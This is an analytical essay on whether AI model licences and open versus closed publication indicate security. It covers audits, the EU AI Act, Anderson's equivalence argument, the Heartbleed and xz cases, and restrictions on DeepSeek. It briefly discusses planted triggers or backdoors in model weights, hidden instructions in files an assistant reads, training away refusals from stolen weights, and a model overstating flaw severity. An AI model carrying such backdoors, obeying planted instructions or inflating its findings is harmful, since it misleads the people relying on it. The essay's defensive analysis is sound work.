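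Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which offers them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's standard for outside evaluators is "appropriate" access, a term it does not define. In the United States, some proposed federal legislation would require audits of the leading AI companies.

Courts may obtain information that auditors can't, because a lawsuit, unlike an embedded evaluator, can force a company to hand over internal records and make its employees testify under oath. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". For now, the figure of 80 is an allegation that OpenAI can contest. Lawsuits are slow, begin after something has gone wrong, and may end in a settlement that keeps the records private.

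As a customer, the agency has one form of leverage that doesn't depend on new laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules. The agency could make its contract conditional on a current SOC 2 Type 2 report covering the servers that will handle its code. It could also ask which evaluators, if any, have examined the model for planted behaviour and on what terms, and request prompt notice of any change to the model. If the company won't disclose those terms, the agency has reason to discount the evaluators' conclusions.

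## Whether licences and publication policies indicate security

The agency can try to negotiate a contract for the closed assistant, but it can only accept or decline the open-weight model's standard licence. This difference does not show which model is more secure. One member of the team may prefer the open-weight model because anyone can examine it, and another may prefer the closed model because its developer can monitor and repair it, but both are judging a model by how its developer publishes it.

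### What a licence does

A licence can give the agency permission to copy, change and pass on a developer's files, which copyright might otherwise prevent. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, permits all three, provided that the licence text stays with the copies. It also provides the software "as is", without warranty. The Apache 2.0 licence adds a permission covering patents and disclaims warranty too. Neither licence contains test results, and a developer can attach either one to a file without asking anyone to examine it.

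| Terms | Examples | What the user may do | What this means for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Gemma 4), MIT (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5) | Use, change and share the weights for almost any purpose | Anyone may test or retrain the weights and publish the results |
| Use-restricted licence | Meta's licence for Llama | The same within limits; Meta forbids some uses, and the largest companies need separate permission | Anyone who accepts the limits may test the weights, though some tests may come close to a forbidden use |
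| Proprietary terms | The terms for using Claude or ChatGPT | Send requests to the developer's service | The developer decides which tests to allow; a negotiated contract may add promises about security |

Permissive licences have become the norm for leading open-weight models, with Llama as the exception, according to the AI Central newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

Changing a model's licence does not change its weights, so a model released under Apache 2.0 would give the same answers under a much stricter licence. Any connection between licences and security must therefore be indirect. A licence may affect who looks for flaws and what they can do about them, or developers who choose a certain licence may work more or less carefully than others.

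Licence restrictions on use don't make a model harder to misuse. Meta's terms forbid using Llama to develop illegal weapons, which gives Meta grounds to act against someone who does, but the weights work just as well for a user who ignores the terms. A model with such restrictions also doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires permission to use the system for any purpose.

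A permissive licence isn't enough to qualify as open source either. Slides published by the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Mixtral and Granite, whose developers have used Apache 2.0, alongside Llama as models that don't comply. The definition covers more than the weights, so an auditor should check what else was released before relying on the label "open source".

### Openness as a source of security

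In a July 2024 essay in favour of open-source AI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that open systems should be safer because they are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized", and that open-source software had historically been more secure for this reason (quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*).

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) puts the case more fully. Mozilla, Hugging Face and Meta were among the first signatories. The signatories argue that outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified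 versions are hard to trace.

The argument about defenders is especially strong for open-source maintainers. The programmer antirez argues that maintainers outside a company's cybersecurity programme miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can get access to the strongest models or train open-weight ones to find bugs.

Openness helps the agency most by letting it act on a suspicion. The agency can run a backdoor scanner on an open-weight assistant without asking permission, and others can repeat the search on the same file. But the evidence in the letter that scrutiny makes models more secure is an analogy with open-source software, and the letter cites no measurements of models.

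Many signatories would also benefit commercially. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run these models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed despite offering mostly closed models, so readers can't infer from a company's signature how it publishes its own best model.

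### Keeping control of the weights

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that open weights may be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. Casper and colleagues explain that a closed developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. It can also repair or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

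Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years, so the attacker would have an advantage even if both sides had the same model.

Although he is a leading critic of open weights, he opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In Anthropic's statement of its position, he writes that the size of any extra risk from open weights "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

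Anthropic has a commercial interest here too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, and reports critics' concern that rules could entrench the largest companies.

The case for closed weights is that they let the developer monitor misuse, repair flaws and withdraw a dangerous model. The developer may still monitor badly or decide that a repair costs too much, and the agency would need evidence from inside the company to know. The same control also lets the developer change or withdraw a model on which the agency depends.

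### Published weights and readable source

A third group doubts that the comparison with open-source software works. In a July 2025 interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Amodei said that with open source you can see the source code, but "here we can't see inside the model". He thought many of the usual benefits, such as people adding to one another's work, therefore don't carry over in the same way. He also called open source a "red herring", but he was answering a question about whether free models threatened Anthropic's business. He meant that he judges a rival by how good its model is, and was not addressing whether publishing weights makes a model secure.

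Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that open source works well for operating systems but that people can't scrutinise AI models in the same way, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* agrees about the difference. Anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, from its source code, but even a language model's creators find it hard to repeat its training. Unlike Amodei, the Initiative concludes that developers should release more than the weights, because people need the code and data behind a faulty model to fix it.

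This objection is strong against the claim that published weights are as inspectable as source code, but weaker against publishing them at all, since the weights allow searches and experiments that a chat window does not. Anthropic's business partly supports this. In the same interview, Amodei said the company increasingly offers fine-tuning through cloud services and was looking at ways to let customers investigate a model's activations.

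### Kerckhoffs's principle

Advocates of openness often appeal to a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. The key is short, and its owner can replace it.

Under the principle, designers may keep a design private, but they shouldn't rely on a secret that they can't replace if it leaks. A closed model's weights are such a secret. Many servers may hold copies, and a company can't change stolen weights overnight as it would a password. An auditor who follows the principle would ask which of the model's safeguards would survive a theft. Filters on the company's servers would not apply to the stolen copy, and the thief could train away the model's refusals. A developer that publishes its weights has to face this problem before release, but a closed developer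 faces it too unless it can be sure that nobody will ever steal its weights.

### Anderson's argument

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions.

He started from a model of how software improves as people test it and fix what they find. Testers find the easiest flaws first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. After t hours of testing, the rate at which further testing exposes flaws is about

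K/t,

where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, an attacker who starts after 10,000 hours of testing will need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.

Anderson's example in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later restatement, is that every flaw is five times harder to find without the source code. The table applies this figure to four situations, the last of which extends his reasoning to theft.

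| Who has the source code | What 10,000 hours of testing achieve | Time an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours' worth | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,000 hours' worth | 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 hours |
| Only the testers | 10,000 hours' worth | 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 hours |
| Only an attacker, who has stolen it | 2,000 hours' worth | 2,000 hours |

The first two rows have the same result. Closing the code makes the attacker five times slower, but it also leaves more of the easy flaws in place, and these two effects cancel out.

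A closed AI developer would claim to be in the third row, because its own staff test with the weights and attackers work without them. Anderson considered a similar case, where employees test with the source code before outsiders test without it. He thought the employees' advantage would soon stop mattering, because tens of thousands of outside testers put in so much more effort. The developer's advantage therefore depends on how much of the total testing it does with its deeper access. If outsiders did most of the testing through a chat window and an attacker stole the weights, the case could be closer to the fourth row.

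Anderson's result about open and closed systems assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He meant it to direct attention to cases where these assumptions fail, and did not conclude that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice.

He also described a situation that favours attackers whether or not the code is open. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each so rare that it takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. An attacker, who needs only one of them, will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find and fix about 1,000 of them, which only raises the attacker's time to about 1,001 hours. Language models may well be like this, since many different rare prompts can get past the same safeguard.

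### The record of open-source software

The software that people cite in favour of openness has a mixed security record. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypted the traffic of a large share of websites. A missing check on a message's length let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014. OpenSSL had very few maintainers, and letting anyone inspect the code did not ensure that enough people did. After the disclosure, though, programmers could see exactly what was wrong, and the fix took only a few lines.

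The flaw in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, was deliberate. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that could give the attacker access to other people's servers. The attacker hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data and put part of the script that activated it only in the release archives, so someone who read only the source code in the public repository would have missed that part.

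Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. The project's openness had given the attacker a way in, but it also let Freund trace the delay through the code. Most Linux users never received the affected versions. The hidden files are the closest software equivalent of a model's weights, because reviewers could look at them but couldn't tell what they did.

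AI has since found much older flaws in open code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Claude Mythos Preview found it during about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automatic testing tools had missed in the video software FFmpeg.

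These discoveries are evidence that public code has not yet had enough scrutiny, but they don't show that secret code is safer. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that the same model could reverse-engineer closed-source software and build attacks on it. If AI makes missing source code less of an obstacle, the factor of five in Anderson's example shrinks towards one, and secrecy gives less protection.

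The discoveries also weaken the assumption that someone fixes each flaw as soon as it is found. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Part of the delay is deliberate, because researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Still, finding flaws now seems much faster than fixing them.

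These figures come from the company that sells the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the company's earlier data and objected that it withheld details. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside reviewers confirmed 90.8% of the 1,900 candidate flaws they had examined by May, but these were probably not a random sample of the 23,019 the model had produced. The model also overstated the severity of many flaws. It rated eight of those with official vulnerability numbers as critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring.

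### Why models are harder to repair

Getting repairs installed is much harder for open-weight models than for other software. After Heartbleed, website owners had good reason to install the repair, because the flaw let strangers attack them. But a person who misuses an open-weight model has their own copy of it. If they want help with a weapon, they have no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse, and they can keep the old version indefinitely.

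No amount of testing by defenders will remove the flaws in these copies. In Anderson's terms, t stops growing on the day of release, while attackers can keep searching for flaws and sharing what they learn. Developers of closed models at least have a chance to use what they learn to protect every customer at once. This is the strongest argument for closed weights, and it applies mainly to models capable of serious harm.

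The agency faces a different attacker, someone who hides instructions in the files that its assistant reads. The agency owns its copy of the model and wants to protect it. It can install a better version, add a filter or switch the assistant off, so it matters much less that nobody can recall other people's copies. But the attacker can download the same weights and practise on them in private, while an attacker on a closed model has to practise through a service whose provider may notice.

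Even a willing owner can't repair a model the way programmers repaired OpenSSL, because the usual remedy, more training, may stop one attack but leave a reworded version of it working. Anderson's other assumptions are doubtful too. Attackers with the weights can use gradients to find flaws instead of searching at random. Flaws in different models aren't independent, since attacks built on an open model have worked on closed ones.

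So Anderson's equivalence can't be used to argue that publishing weights makes no difference to security, but this doesn't show that open-weight models are always less secure.

### DeepSeek, Meta and the missing comparison

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, the security company Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's public-facing systems. Within minutes, it found a database that anyone on the internet could open and fully control without a password. The database contained more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chat histories. DeepSeek quickly closed off access after Wiz reported the problem.

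The exposed messages came from DeepSeek's own service. Someone running a downloaded copy of R1 on a private server would not have sent DeepSeek those messages. The permissive licence on the weights was no evidence of how well DeepSeek protected its databases. The database exposure doesn't suggest that the weights contain a backdoor, but it does count against trusting DeepSeek with the agency's code, which is part of the agency's fourth claim.

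Meta's record makes it hard to treat a company's publication policy as permanent. A year after his essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta has since signed the letter in favour of open weights, and it has released both open and closed models. Because the same company makes both, the difference in their licences can't indicate a difference in how carefully it protects its servers.

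No published study appears to isolate the effect of a licence on a model's security. AISI's comparisons of open and closed models measure capabilities, and transparency scores measure what companies disclose. CrowdStrike's finding about political words and insecure code concerned one developer's model, so it can't separate the effect of the licence from that of the developer's country or the model's training.

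Comparing average attack success rates for open and closed models would be misleading. Suppose that attacks succeed 10% of the time against models from developers with large safety budgets and 40% of the time against the rest, whatever the licence. If 8 of 10 closed models come from those developers but only 2 of 10 open ones do, the averages will be 16% for closed models and 34% for open ones. An open licence would appear to roughly double the risk, although in this example it has no effect.

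Capability is another confounder, because a more capable model may be better at recognising an attack and also do more damage when one succeeds. Country is a third, as many leading open-weight models come from China, where developers work under different laws and with different access to chips. Test conditions often differ as well, since evaluators may test the closed service with its filters on and the open weights with none.

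The best study would have attackers with equal skill and time target copies of the same weights, some available only through a service and others free to download. It would measure the effect of access and safeguards. The licence's wording could matter only by changing what people did with the copies.

### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers sometimes reduce a developer's duties based on the model's licence. Article 53 of the EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. It waives both duties if the licence lets people access, use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training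 content.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it includes restrictions such as limiting use to research or capping the number of users. Meta's licence for Llama would therefore not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

The waiver is based on the assumption that publication gives outsiders much of the information the documents would have contained. That is reasonable for the architecture, which anyone can read from the published files. It is much less reasonable for the training process and the origin of the data, which the documentation has to describe and which nobody can work out from the weights. A developer could qualify for the waiver without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

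The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Whatever the licence, their developers must run adversarial tests on them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models adequately. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

This exception assumes that a model's capability matters more than its licence and that computing power is a fair guide to capability. The evidence supports the first assumption better than the second. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per active parameter for each token of training data. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Distillation, in which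 developers train one model on another's answers, can also produce a capable model with much less compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices that it is dangerous.

A separate exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk uses. If an agency in the EU used an open-weight model to decide who is entitled to benefits, the model's licence wouldn't exempt the agency from the duties for high-risk systems.

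### Government restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 paid little attention to its permissive licence. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's regulator had new downloads of the app suspended for about two months while it examined how the company handled personal data. Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices.

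These measures assume that the risk depends on who runs the service and which country's laws apply to it. That is sensible for the app, because users' messages go to a Chinese company that the Chinese authorities may be able to compel to hand them over. The exposed database gave another reason for caution. Running the weights on the agency's own server removes this privacy risk, as long as the server doesn't send the messages elsewhere, but the weights could still contain a planted trigger because the same company trained them.

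By July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argued that this would do nothing about deliberate misuse, because the people behind an attack are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. That is a good objection to a ban meant to stop misuse, but it doesn't address the concern that the businesses themselves could be sabotaged. A model's country of origin may be a reason to search it more thoroughly for signs of sabotage, but it can't show what the search would find.

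A ban based on origin would also have to define where a model comes from. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, and some of these were built on Meta's Llama. Anyone can train such a model further and publish it under a new name. If the rules forbid Chinese models, the agency will have to find out which models its assistant was derived from, and it must comply even if its own tests found nothing wrong. Choosing an approved model would satisfy the rules, but the agency would still have to search that model for a trigger.
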